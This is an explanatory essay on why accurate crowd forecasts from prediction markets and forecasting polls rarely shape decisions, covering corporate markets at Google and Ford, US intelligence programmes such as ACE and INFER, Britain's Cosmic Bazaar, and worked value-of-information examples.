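# Why accurate forecasts go unused in institutional decisions

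## When a forecast is worth acting on

Judgmental forecasting means using human reasoning to assign numerical probabilities to future events, usually where there is too little data for a statistical model. Researchers have spent decades studying who does it well and how best to combine many people's estimates, and companies, governments and charities have tried most of the methods they found. The resulting forecasts often beat the planning tools, expert reports and meetings that organisations otherwise rely on, but few organisations have gone on to use them in making decisions.

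Robin Hanson, an economist who has long advocated betting on business and policy questions, described the puzzle of unused forecasts in *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, a 2011 essay for Cato Unbound. He had been trying to sell companies internal markets in which their employees would forecast sales and project completion dates. The companies usually accepted that such forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but still did not want them.

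So ignorance of the method can't be the full explanation. Hanson argues that accuracy is a small part of what managers want from a forecast. A manager who champions a big project needs a coalition behind it, and a late drop in the odds of success can break up that coalition. If the project fails, people look for someone to blame, and a record of respected colleagues doubting it in advance is awkward for the manager. Teams may also work hardest when they think a deadline is neither safe nor hopeless, which gives their manager a reason to keep the true odds vague.

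On this account, institutions reject useful forecasts because they are unwelcome. They may also reject a forecast that is accurate and cheap because it is of no use to the person who receives it. This second kind of rejection is not political, but it looks the same from outside.

### How a crowd produces a probability

A crowd forecast combines many people's estimates into a single probability. One source is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 when a candidate wins and nothing otherwise, a price of $0.54 amounts to a probability of 54%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can make money by trading, which moves the price towards their own estimate.

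The other common method is a prediction poll, in which people state probabilities and an algorithm combines them. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the best-known poll for a US government tournament. Its algorithm, which Paal describes in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, gave extra weight to people who had good records and updated their forecasts often, then pushed the combined figure closer to 0% or 100%. Tetlock and Mellers called the top 2% of their participants superforecasters.

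Both methods are usually judged by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), averaged over questions. Someone who states 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The score depends only on the probability and the outcome, not on what anyone did with the forecast.

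### What happened inside companies

Evidence from three companies supports the claim about accuracy fairly well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly vehicle sales had a 25% lower squared error than the company's experts' forecasts, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Google and Koch had no formal expert forecasts, but an expert had divided the possible outcomes into ranges meant to be equally likely. Market prices from the first day of trading were more accurate than those equal odds. Traders at Google and Ford tended to be too optimistic about their employers, but at Google this bias faded as more experienced traders bet against it.

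Cowgill and Zitzewitz also tell one story of a market price influencing a decision. For six quarters in a row, Google missed its goal of hiring a senior executive to lead a new project, and employees had bet heavily against its success. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive joked about the lack of "brown-nosing" in the odds, then said that management had looked into the problem and changed both its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted. Google met the goal that quarter. This is weak evidence for the market's influence, since management could have learned much the same thing from six missed quarters. Hanson, in *Morale Markets vs Decision Markets*, put Google's markets among those that managers allow mainly to join a fad, track the mood of the staff and let people feel heard.

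*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), a report for the lending company Upstart, lists more than two dozen large firms that had tried prediction markets and finds that most gave them up after a trial. Hewlett-Packard's market beat the company's own sales forecasts but seems to have ended when its academic partners left. Google's stopped after its main advocates moved on, though the company later started another. The three authors, all forecasters themselves, were much surer that the markets had failed to catch on than they were of any reason for it.

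Cost is one possible reason that institutions don't use forecasts. Yagudin and colleagues imagine 20 employees, paid $50 to $500 an hour, who each spend one to four hours on a prediction market, for a total of $1,000 to $40,000 in wages. They roughly estimate that Google's whole programme cost $1.5 million, but their range of $50,000 to $15 million is too wide to support a firm conclusion. Forecasting need not be expensive, however. Paal reports that Norway's defence research establishment ran a three-year tournament with 1,375 participants and 240 questions using less than half of one researcher's annual work, most of it spent writing the questions.

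Nuño Sempere, one of the three, thought high overhead, low performance and low applicability were better explanations than Hanson's account of self-serving managers. He pointed out that companies buy statistical forecasts of sales, supply chains and weather, which they presumably would not do if managers hated accuracy as such. The argument is good but not decisive, because a sales model doesn't produce a public ranking in which junior staff outperform their boss.

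Adam Siegel has probably watched more forecasting projects than anyone, and blames managers when they fail. Siegel founded the prediction-market firm Inkling Markets in 2006 and the forecasting-software firm Cultivate Labs in 2014, and reviewed work with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks in a reply to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 attack on philanthropic spending in the field. According to Siegel, clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because nobody used the predictions, and never because of bad software or inaccurate predictions. Siegel says organisations ignored strikingly accurate forecasts of product demand, launch dates and budget overruns because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

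Siegel sells the software in question, and clients who leave may politely withhold their real reasons. The larger problem is that "nobody used the predictions" itself needs explaining. The usefulness of a forecast that a project will overrun its budget depends on what the manager could still do about it. Yagudin and colleagues suspect that managers of late projects take the available measures to catch up, or don't, regardless of the forecast.

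Michael Story worked on Tetlock's project and often hears from leaders eager to set up their own tournament. Politics isn't an obstacle for these leaders, but Story still advises nearly all of them against it. His reasons, in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, start with the fact that a tournament is a game and needs players. Players want clear questions with unambiguous rules, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles before a given date. But the leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea, or what to do about it. Few questions suit both, and keeping the players happy reduces the number further.

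Story adds that someone has to know a risk exists before they can write a question about it, so a tournament won't reveal dangers nobody has thought of. Much of what it reveals is about the participants (who is well calibrated, who changes their mind sensibly) rather than the world. Running one costs at least six figures, by Story's estimate, and most employees don't enjoy it. A firm with 100,000 staff can find the hundred who do, but a small one can't. Story makes exceptions for subjects people have strong reasons to lie about, and for finding talented forecasters an organisation can consult later. During the Covid pandemic, according to Story, skilled forecasters shared most of their useful insights in group chats, private briefings and tweets rather than on the official platforms.

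Story also admits to having a stake, since the Swift Centre, where Story works, offers briefings from forecasters as an alternative. Still, the testimony goes against the interests of forecasters as a group. Story finds it self-serving of them to dwell on bureaucratic politics and ignorance, the reasons a study of US intelligence agencies gave for forecasts going unused. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* makes a similar complaint, that forecasters give precise answers to questions officials never asked.

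In *Forecasting newsletter looking back at 2021*, Sempere did not yet see forecasters "meaningfully driving policy" anywhere and invited readers to supply counterexamples. Sempere (2025), in *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting*, uses the term "Cassandra problem" to mean that being right doesn't matter unless the prediction is somewhere people will use it. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, compares prediction markets with the stock market. Someone who buys a stake in a company is forecasting that it will succeed and also helping it succeed, so the forecast and the decision are made together. A bet on an event has no such link, and Sempere thinks this puts prediction markets at risk of becoming casinos.

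### What counts as using a forecast

People who disagree about whether anyone uses forecasts often mean different things by "use". In the weakest sense, a decision-maker has seen the number. Google's staff had all seen theirs, because the company displayed its market prices on the front page of its intranet. In a stronger sense, the decision-maker also believes the number is about right. Hanson's companies got roughly this far with the method as a whole. But a manager who already thought a launch had a 30% chance of slipping can believe a forecast of 30% and have no reason to change their mind. The forecast has more effect if it changes a belief, and more still if the new belief changes a decision.

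Different things go wrong at each of these steps. When decision-makers don't believe a forecast, better explanation may help. Finney (2019), in *Communicating the Forecast*, asked decision-makers what was missing from the numbers they received, and their answers included agreed assumptions and "a story-not a spreadsheet". Explanation helps much less when people believe a forecast but it isn't relevant to any action they can take.

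According to Eli Lifland, the third author of the Upstart report and a successful forecaster, for a crowd forecast to have an impact, someone first has to write questions whose answers would affect an important decision. The forecasts then have to be accurate and trustworthy enough, and the decision-makers have to be willing to use them.

Hanson and Siegel attribute the failure to the last condition. Lifland doubted that it was the main obstacle at the philanthropic organisations Lifland knew best, because several had been keen on forecasts but had still not received any worth relying on. Part of the trouble was how forecasting platforms reward people. Lifland once spent months predicting every question on the website Metaculus that would resolve within a year and a half, because doing so was the way to climb the leaderboard. A few days of research on one important question would have done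 more good. Sharing a good argument also helped rivals catch up, so forecasters had a reason to keep their arguments to themselves. Decision-makers then receive a number with little reasoning attached, which gives them some reason not to trust it.

### Putting a price on a forecast

Suppose a warehouse manager can spend £10,000 on flood barriers that would prevent a loss of £100,000 if the river floods. Putting the barriers up makes sense when the probability of a flood times £100,000 is more than £10,000, so the probability must be above 10%. This is the action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. It depends on the cost of the barriers and the loss they would prevent, not on how likely a flood is. People tend to treat 50% as the threshold, a habit that Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, warned against in September 2025.

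The manager initially puts the chance of a flood at 15%. That is above the threshold, so without further information the manager puts up the barriers, at a cost of 10. Suppose a forecast will revise the chance to either 5% or 25%, with equal probability. At 5%, the manager leaves the barriers in storage and faces an expected loss of 5. At 25%, the manager puts them up at a cost of 10. With the forecast, the average expected cost falls from 10 to 7.5. This reduction of 2.5 is the value of information, which is the average improvement in the decision's outcome from having the forecast.

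A second manager has the same barriers and stock but a site nearer the river, and puts the chance of a flood at 30% before seeing the forecast. The forecast for this site will be either 20% or 40%. Both are above the 10% threshold, so the manager will put up the barriers at a cost of 10 in either case, and the forecast is worth nothing.

Both forecasts improve the expected Brier score by 0.01, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. If a probability *p* is calibrated (for example, events given a 20% probability happen 20% of the time), its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*). For the first manager, the starting belief of 15% has an expected score of 0.1275, and the forecast averages 0.1175. For the second, the figures are 0.21 and 0.20. The improvement equals the variance of the forecast, which is 0.1² because each forecast moves the probability up or down by ten points.

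| | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 15% | 30% |
| Forecast comes out at | 5% or 25% | 20% or 40% |
| Expected cost without the forecast | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost with it | 7.5 | 10 |
| Value of information | 2.5 | 0 |
| Improvement in expected Brier score | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A forecast's value also depends on how much the manager trusts it. Suppose the first manager only half believes the forecaster and moves halfway from 15% towards the forecast. A forecast of 5% then lowers the manager's belief to exactly 10%, where acting and not acting are equally good. With any less trust, the manager puts up the barriers every time and loses the whole 2.5. The organisation is then ignoring a useful forecast, whereas the second manager could ignore the forecast just as completely and lose nothing.

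Counting changed decisions won't reliably distinguish the two managers either. Even if the first manager fully trusts the forecast, half of the time they put up the barriers, as they would have done without it. An observer has to find out what the manager would have done if the forecast had been different, and organisations rarely record that. The price of the forecast also matters. A price of 3 is too high for the first manager, however accurate the forecast is.

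The zero in the second column depends on the choice being all or nothing. A manager who could vary the number and cost of barriers might benefit from distinguishing 20% from 40%. This may be part of why companies buy statistical sales forecasts so readily, since a factory can order slightly more or fewer parts every week. Decisions about whether to cancel a project or enter a market are closer to all or nothing, and many accurate forecasts will fall on the same side of the threshold as the belief they replace.

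Some organisations fix the threshold for action in advance. Sempere's review of forecasting in 2020 describes how the Red Cross and Red Crescent societies release money automatically once the forecast of a flood or other disaster passes a set level, so that help arrives before the disaster. In Bangladesh in 2017, people who received cash this way were less malnourished during the flood. The arrangement meets all three of Lifland's conditions, and it prevents anyone from ignoring an inconvenient forecast on the day. Someone must also work out beforehand what the money would do. *Decision Modeling to Increase Forecast Usability* (Taylor, 2025) recommends doing this generally, by drawing a formal model of the decision so that forecasters can see how their forecast will affect it.

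Many decisions are less tidy. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by a practitioner who advises decision-makers, gives the example of the bidding war for the media company Warner. Anyone could bet on who would win, but a large shareholder such as BlackRock cared about how each outcome would affect the share price, the industry and its own exposure, which it could not learn from a forecast of the winner alone. The essay's main claim is that accurate AI forecasts won't make much difference by themselves, even as they become cheap and abundant. Sempere's overhead explanation at least partly suggests the opposite, because if labour costs held companies back, adoption should rise as those costs fall.

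### If the policy happens, and because of it

The manager in the flood example knew what the barriers would do. A government considering sanctions, or a board considering a new chief executive, usually doesn't know what its decision would do, and would like a forecast of that too. It would naturally ask for a conditional forecast, the probability that an event happens if some other event or policy comes first. Hanson has proposed building a whole system of government on markets that make such forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz explain that the organisers of these markets cancel all trades if nobody takes the decision, so the price reflects only the cases in which somebody does.

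An accurate forecast of what will follow a policy can still mislead decision-makers about the policy's effect. Take an invented example in which half of all international crises are grave and half are mild. Sanctions reduce the chance of war from 40% to 30% in a grave crisis and from 10% to 5% in a mild one. Governments impose them in nine out of ten grave crises and one out of ten mild ones. A perfectly calibrated crowd of forecasters that can't tell which kind of crisis it is looking at will put the chance of war at 27.5% if the government imposes sanctions and 13% if it doesn't. A minister who reads the difference as the effect of sanctions will conclude that they roughly double the risk. Imposing sanctions in every crisis, rather than in none, would lower the average risk from 25% to 17.5%.

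The crowd forecasts correctly when it treats news of sanctions as evidence that the crisis is grave. But to learn what the policy causes, the minister needs to compare crises that are alike in everything except the sanctions. The crowd's forecasts show the policy's effect if the crowd knows everything the government knows when it decides, or if the government makes some of its decisions at random, which seems more feasible for website designs than for sanctions. Ford avoided the problem in its markets on new car features by showing every feature to a focus group regardless of its market price, so no trade had to be cancelled.

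Ordinary forecasts have a related defect. A reader commenting on Sempere's newsletter about 2021 observed that a market price already includes what traders expect the decision-maker to do. That makes the price of little use to someone deciding whether to intervene. The reader thought that even a fairly poor model is often more helpful, because it lets people see how the outcome might change with their decision.

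### Warnings that look wrong because someone listened

Many forecasts that organisations care about are hard to check afterwards, because acting on them changes whether the event happens. Flood forecasts are easier to check, because the river rises whether or not the barriers go up. Suppose a software project has a 25% chance of missing its deadline if nobody intervenes, and the manager can ensure it finishes on time by adding engineers at a cost of 10. A forecaster announces 25% and the manager adds the engineers. If this happens on a hundred projects, all of them finish on time and the forecaster's Brier score is 0.0625. A colleague who forecast 5% for every project would have scored 0.0025 and looked far more accurate, but a manager who relied on the colleague would have let about 25 projects run late.

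The forecaster can't fix this by taking the manager's reaction into account. If the announced chance is above the 10% threshold, the manager adds engineers and the true chance falls to zero, and if it is below, the manager leaves the project alone and the true chance is 25%, so no announced number can be right. The economist Oskar Morgenstern suspected in 1928 that public forecasts would always defeat themselves this way. Two papers in 1954, one of them by Herbert Simon, proved that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it, but the proofs require a response that changes smoothly with the forecast, and the manager's response jumps at 10%.

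Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, tell this history and work out what happens when the forecaster is also unsure how strongly the decision-maker will react. In their model, the outcome is the sum of the underlying state of affairs, the decision-maker's action and chance. A more extreme forecast provokes a stronger reaction, and because the size of that reaction is uncertain, the outcome becomes harder to predict. A forecaster who wants the smallest squared error will therefore shade the forecast towards zero. The forecast will then be systematically biased, and an outside auditor who applies the usual tests will conclude that the forecaster is irrational.

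Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's real-world case is the inflation forecast that US Federal Reserve staff prepare for the committee that sets interest rates, which is probably among the most heavily used forecasts anywhere. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, an extra percentage point in the forecast went with roughly an extra point of inflation a year later. By the mid-2000s the relationship had turned negative, and in the last part of the data, which end in 2016, it was indistinguishable from zero. The staff may have got worse at forecasting. But the relationship would also disappear if the central bank reacted to every forecast and always hit its target, because inflation would then be the same whatever the staff had predicted. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that this feedback is the only explanation, and the data alone aren't enough to determine the cause.

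A forecaster can avoid this problem by making the forecast conditional, such as 25% if nobody adds engineers. The manager needs that number, but once engineers are added, the condition is no longer met and the forecast can't be scored. A forecaster whose reputation depends on a Brier score is therefore safer forecasting questions that nobody will act on.

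## The US intelligence community's forecasting programmes

In 2010 the US intelligence community began two experiments with crowd forecasting. One was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network and admitted only government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance. They traded with points rather than money. The Pentagon had proposed a market in geopolitical events in 2003 and quickly dropped it after an outcry about people betting on national security. By January 2018 the new market had received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

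The other experiment was the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which ran from 2010 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, paid several teams to find the best way of combining forecasts from members of the public. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. It weighted forecasts by track record, taught participants to resist common biases and use base rates (how often similar events have happened before), and had them work in groups.

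Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, found that the two programmes had almost no effect on intelligence reports. They call this surprising because both often produced more accurate forecasts than traditional analysis. The finding is more surprising if the evidence for that accuracy is strong.

### The evidence on accuracy

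On 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method, a poll that combined ordinary participants with superforecasters, was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*. Both work for Good Judgment, and they acknowledge that they have no data comparing superforecasters alone with the market. Yet people often retell the result as superforecasters beating professionals with access to secrets by 30%, as Servan-Schreiber (2026) did as recently as July 2026 in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*.

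*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb, attributes part of the gap between the project's forecasters and the intelligence analysts to the algorithm that combined the project's forecasts. The two groups did about equally well when each traded in its own market, and a simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. A commenter on the review, who had co-written a report on the subject, added that nobody knows whether the analysts were forecasting in their own fields. A specialist in the Horn of Africa, for example, might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The agencies could perhaps have got much of the improvement by polling their own analysts and combining the answers better.

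Policymakers normally read written reports, which that comparison did not test. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the market with 41 well-regarded reports, each the joint view of analysts from several agencies. The reports made forecasts in prose. In an invented but typical example, a report might warn that a country "will be more at risk of widespread internal violence". Stastny and Lehner turned such passages into 99 questions and posted them on the market. They also recruited five experienced analysts to read the reports and state the probability they implied for each question, though most questions went to only two or three of the five.

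On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcome (1 or 0), and the readers' interpretations of the reports were 0.416 away. The market's access to later news doesn't seem to explain its lead, although the questions went up at least 13 days after each report came out. The lead was smaller on the questions with the longest delays, and it remained when the readers updated their interpretations for current events.

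Neither source was well calibrated. Only four of the 15 events with a market probability of around 70% happened. An official who trusted the market and acted on any forecast above 50% would have acted on all 15.

Mandel (2019), a Canadian defence researcher, objected in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* that the study had not really measured the accuracy of the reports. Before opening each report, the readers had also given their own forecasts. Working alone, they had an average Brier score of 0.194, against 0.188 for the market, a difference well within chance. After they read the reports, their score improved to 0.150, slightly better than the market's. The reports also looked more accurate when the people reading them were better forecasters, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect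 compared the market with five analysts who weren't trading in it.

Mandel's objection is strong when applied to what the analysts knew. They may have known as much as the market, and readers may have misinterpreted their reports. However, some correlation between a reader's own forecast and their interpretation is likely, because both concern the same event. Policymakers also have to infer a probability from the prose. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, the interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. The study is therefore better evidence that the reports were vague than that the market knew more than the analysts.

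The agencies have since tried to make their language more precise. A 2015 revision of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, ties certain words to ranges of probability, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), published by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that such ranges are too wide. Most of the officials interviewed for the report said they would prefer percentages.

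Mandel suggested a simple test in which analysts working in the usual way and traders in the market would answer the same questions. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the agencies did not systematically score their estimates, so an analyst who doubted that the market would improve a report could not look up how accurate the reports already were.

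### A service without an owner

One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market while it was running. That is roughly one report for every 10,000 to 20,000 forecasts. None of the officials knew of any attempt to include prediction poll results in a finished report, although the agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course.

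IARPA's job is to develop methods, so it needed another office to take over the market and run it as a regular service. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments on behalf of all the agencies, took it over but later returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their remit, and the funding expired in 2020.

The lack of an owner is a better explanation for why the market closed than for why analysts ignored it for ten years. During that time, an analyst with the right clearance could have looked up a price and cited it, although one official said that the rules for documenting sources made this awkward.

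### What the officials said

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for half an hour each between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees included regional analysts, military planners and ambassadors, and had worked in government for a median of 12 years. All of them had first-hand knowledge of the market or ACE. The researchers found most of them through earlier forecasting projects and academic contacts, and some interviewees then suggested colleagues.

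The researchers started with five possible explanations, taken from earlier work on new technology, risk communication and bureaucracy. Their main question was how best to get new crowd-forecasting initiatives past the research stage and make them permanent. They counted an answer towards an explanation if any of the three thought the two were related, and discussed their differences until they agreed. An answer could count towards several explanations, and answers counted towards 1.8 on average.

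| Explanation | Typical complaint | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them | 15 (60%) |
| Lack of interest | Decision-makers can't act on numerical probabilities | 14 (56%) |
| Doubts about efficacy | Analysts and officials don't know how accurate the forecasts are | 12 (48%) |
| Ease of use | Busy analysts have no time to learn a new platform | 2 (8%) |
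| Lack of transparency | People don't trust a method they can't follow | 2 (8%) |

The gap between the top three and the other two is too large to be chance, but the order within the top three means little.

Several accounts of office politics resemble Hanson's account of companies. One official thought middle managers would fear a system that recorded where they had been wrong. Another called crowd forecasting "disruptive" because it gives a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's. Such concerns could lead people to reject even a useful forecast. But many of the complaints about lack of interest suggest that the forecasts were not useful enough. One official found the forecasts "interesting, but not immediately relevant", and another thought their designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

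The third explanation assumes that the forecasts were good and people failed to realise it. One former analyst does sound ignorant of the market, having taken its users for "people who were bored in the IC". But an analyst who saw little added value in the crowd's numbers might have been right, because there was little evidence that the market improved on the reports.

The low figure for transparency is probably misleading. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted to know about the method, and others asked who was in the crowd or what evidence it had used. One official said that readers struggled with probabilities when they couldn't see the reasoning behind them. The researchers discuss that remark under lack of interest, though it fits transparency at least as well.

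Asking about the future also affects the count. Advice that the next programme needs a powerful sponsor is coded as evidence that the last one failed for lack of interest. People who had worked with forecasting projects may be more inclined than their colleagues to blame the bureaucracy. Samotin and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees may be unrepresentative and that the interviews recorded perceptions, not causes. Interviews cannot show that an analyst with better incentives would have cited the market, or that a policymaker would have acted differently after reading the citation.

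### Twenty per cent or forty

One official argued that most high-stakes foreign policy decisions don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or a 40% chance of happening. If so, much of the accuracy the agencies paid for was of no use to the people they served.

A forecast's value depends on the action threshold, the probability above which it is better to act. Suppose that evacuating an embassy means a loss of 3 units, and that leaving the staff in place means a loss of 10 if the city falls. The staff should then leave if the probability of the city falling is above 30%. An ambassador who puts it at exactly 30% expects to lose 3 either way. If the ambassador will instead get a forecast of either 20% or 40%, with equal probability, the staff can stay at 20%, with an expected loss of 2, and leave at 40%, with a loss of 3. The average loss falls to 2.5, a saving equal to a sixth of the loss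 from evacuating.

If the loss is 100 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 3%. The staff should then leave at either 20% or 40%, and the official is right that the difference doesn't matter. High stakes often have this effect, since a fairly small precaution against a disaster is worth taking even when the disaster is unlikely. But precision still matters near the new threshold, because the staff at this second embassy should stay at 1% and leave at 5%.

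The remark is therefore plausible for the range the official mentioned, but it isn't a general argument against precise forecasts. Testing it properly would require working out the threshold for each of a set of past decisions. Samotin and colleagues cite research showing that even the difference between 30% and 35% carries reliable information, and experiments in which such details influenced the choices of national security professionals, though a number can influence a choice without improving it. The agencies' rules are also consistent with the official's view, since "likely" covers 25 percentage points, more than the gap between 20% and 40%.

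A bigger difficulty may be that the probability is often for an event other than the one the decision-maker cares about. To turn the invented passage about internal violence into a market question, Stastny and Lehner asked whether two armed groups would have a confrontation that killed at least 100 of their members within a week, with at least ten deaths on each side. Traders need a definition that precise, but a battle in a distant province could meet it without affecting the embassy's staff, whose safety is what the ambassador needs to know about.

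### What the officials proposed

Many interviewees wanted a senior champion who would ask to see the crowd's forecast and could find money for it. One suggested putting some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, because other offices would then want the same attention. Another thought a few stories of a forecast changing a senior official's decision would persuade analysts better than any rigorous study of accuracy. A champion would probably get the forecasts read, but Google's first prediction market also had keen advocates, and it stopped after they moved on.

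A permanent office would be less fragile. "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," one interviewee said. Ten people wanted to give the job to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, and eight preferred the National Intelligence Council, even though it had already given up the market once. Servan-Schreiber describes a poll called Glimt, run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency with the Ukrainian government, that sends the forecasts of 20,000 volunteers directly to Ukrainian intelligence. Servan-Schreiber, who sells forecasting services, doesn't name a decision that the poll changed.

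The most specific proposal was to make analysts mention the crowd's forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement with it. Sixty per cent of the interviewees were in favour. One said it would stop people from cherry-picking the analysis as it went up the chain of command. Opponents thought analysts would treat it as a box to tick, and one warned that it could provoke lasting resistance. Ciocca and colleagues, who also held 25 interviews, probably in the same round, found nearly everyone willing to require an explanation when analysts disagreed with the crowd. Interviewees were more worried about requiring a forecast in every report.

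Even if analysts were unenthusiastic, this narrower duty would create a record of the cases where they and the crowd differed, with a reason for each, so that someone could later check who had been right. That would go some way towards the comparison Mandel wanted. It wouldn't make a forecast on an irrelevant question any more useful. To get more relevant questions, interviewees suggested taking them from the National Security Strategy or from requests by the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign policy. Whoever submits a question could also state what probability would change their decision.

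### The programmes that followed

IARPA kept funding research while the market was running. Its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, from 2016 to 2020, brought together psychologists, computer scientists and others to build systems that combined human judgment with machine methods. Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS), which ran from 2017 to 2021, studied how to estimate what would have happened if something had gone differently, which is closer to what a policymaker needs when choosing a policy. Ciocca and colleagues describe the result as data that could help future research. They also say that some of the government's forecasting programmes advanced the science without a clear user in mind.

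In autumn 2021 a deputy director of national intelligence announced that the National Intelligence Council would launch a new forecasting platform. In February 2022 the University of Maryland and Adam Siegel's company, Cultivate Labs, opened a public site for INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk), building on an earlier Georgetown University project called Foretell. They planned two more platforms for later that year to bring in civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence community. INFER's designers chose questions on technologies such as artificial intelligence and quantum computing, and intended to share the results with US decision-makers.

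The seed money came from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. In February 2024, RAND, a non-profit research organisation that works extensively for the US government, took over INFER and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. At the time, RAND described the classified sites as something INFER had hoped to add in future (RAND, 2024). It hired six of the best forecasters to work directly with its own analysts, so the forecasts had users inside RAND.

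In its review of 2024, RAND (2024) listed the work that the forecasts had supported. Its researchers used them to study Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 election and China's ability to make advanced chip-making equipment. An unnamed part of the US government received forecasts on trouble spots including Syria and the South China Sea, to "create better awareness among decision-makers". This is use in the weaker senses, since officials may have seen the forecasts and even believed them, but RAND doesn't identify a decision that the forecasts changed.

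The initiative has since closed. RAND keeps an archive of 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people on 409 questions, and 183,752 written explanations. The totals cover seven seasons, so they probably include INFER and Foretell. The number of explanations helps address the complaint about numbers without reasoning, though it doesn't show how good the reasoning was. RAND's closing notice doesn't include a date or a reason. The initiative probably closed after the autumn of 2025, because Metaculus's *Predict the Future. Inform public policy* advertised a student tournament starting that October that offered a year's place among RAND's professional forecasters.

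It is harder to establish whether the government runs a successor today, because a classified platform could operate without outsiders knowing. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a December 2024 memo from the Federation of American Scientists (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024), urged the incoming administration to have the Office of the Director of National Intelligence "resume" its work on crowd forecasting, which suggests that the work had lapsed. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a May 2026 RAND paper (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), was still making the case for crowd forecasting. The paper presents forecasting as an addition to techniques analysts already use, such as scenario planning. They may find that easier to accept than a rival source of answers.

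The people Ciocca and colleagues interviewed put the chance that the US government would adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years at 74% on average. Ciocca and colleagues thought this optimism reflected the coming launch of INFER and the apparent success of Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's platform. The forecast's deadline falls between 2027 and 2032, but it will be hard to score because the question didn't define adoption, and by a generous definition the government had already adopted a platform in 2010.

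## The British government and the Swift Centre

In April 2020, the British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, an internal forecasting platform inspired by ACE and the other American programmes. According to INFER (2023), which later worked with the platform, its operator is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a Cabinet Office post responsible for the quality of intelligence analysis.

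Cosmic Bazaar was an online prediction poll in which civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies gave probabilities for questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date. It had 30 to 40 questions open at any time. In the first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, or about eight each, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Only around 200 people took part regularly.

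Participants were limited to public information, so unlike users of the classified American market, they could log on from home. The site ranked them by accuracy and rewarded the best with virtual badges and branded notebooks. It also hid their names, which let a junior data scientist argue with an ambassador. The organisers wanted to find a group of reliable forecasters to consult in a crisis, and to notice distant or slow-moving dangers while most of the government was busy with covid-19.

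The Economist gives one example of the crowd spotting a neglected danger. In October 2020 the organisers asked about Mozambique, and the answers suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was greater than analysts had thought. The forecast prompted other officials to look more closely, and the crowd turned out to be right. But the article doesn't give the probability or mention anything the government did differently as a result, such as changing its travel advice or moving embassy staff. It also describes insights "trickling into" teams that worked on covid-19 and counter-terrorism, but doesn't name a policy that those insights affected. With dozens of questions open at once, a crowd will sometimes disagree with the analysts and be right by luck.

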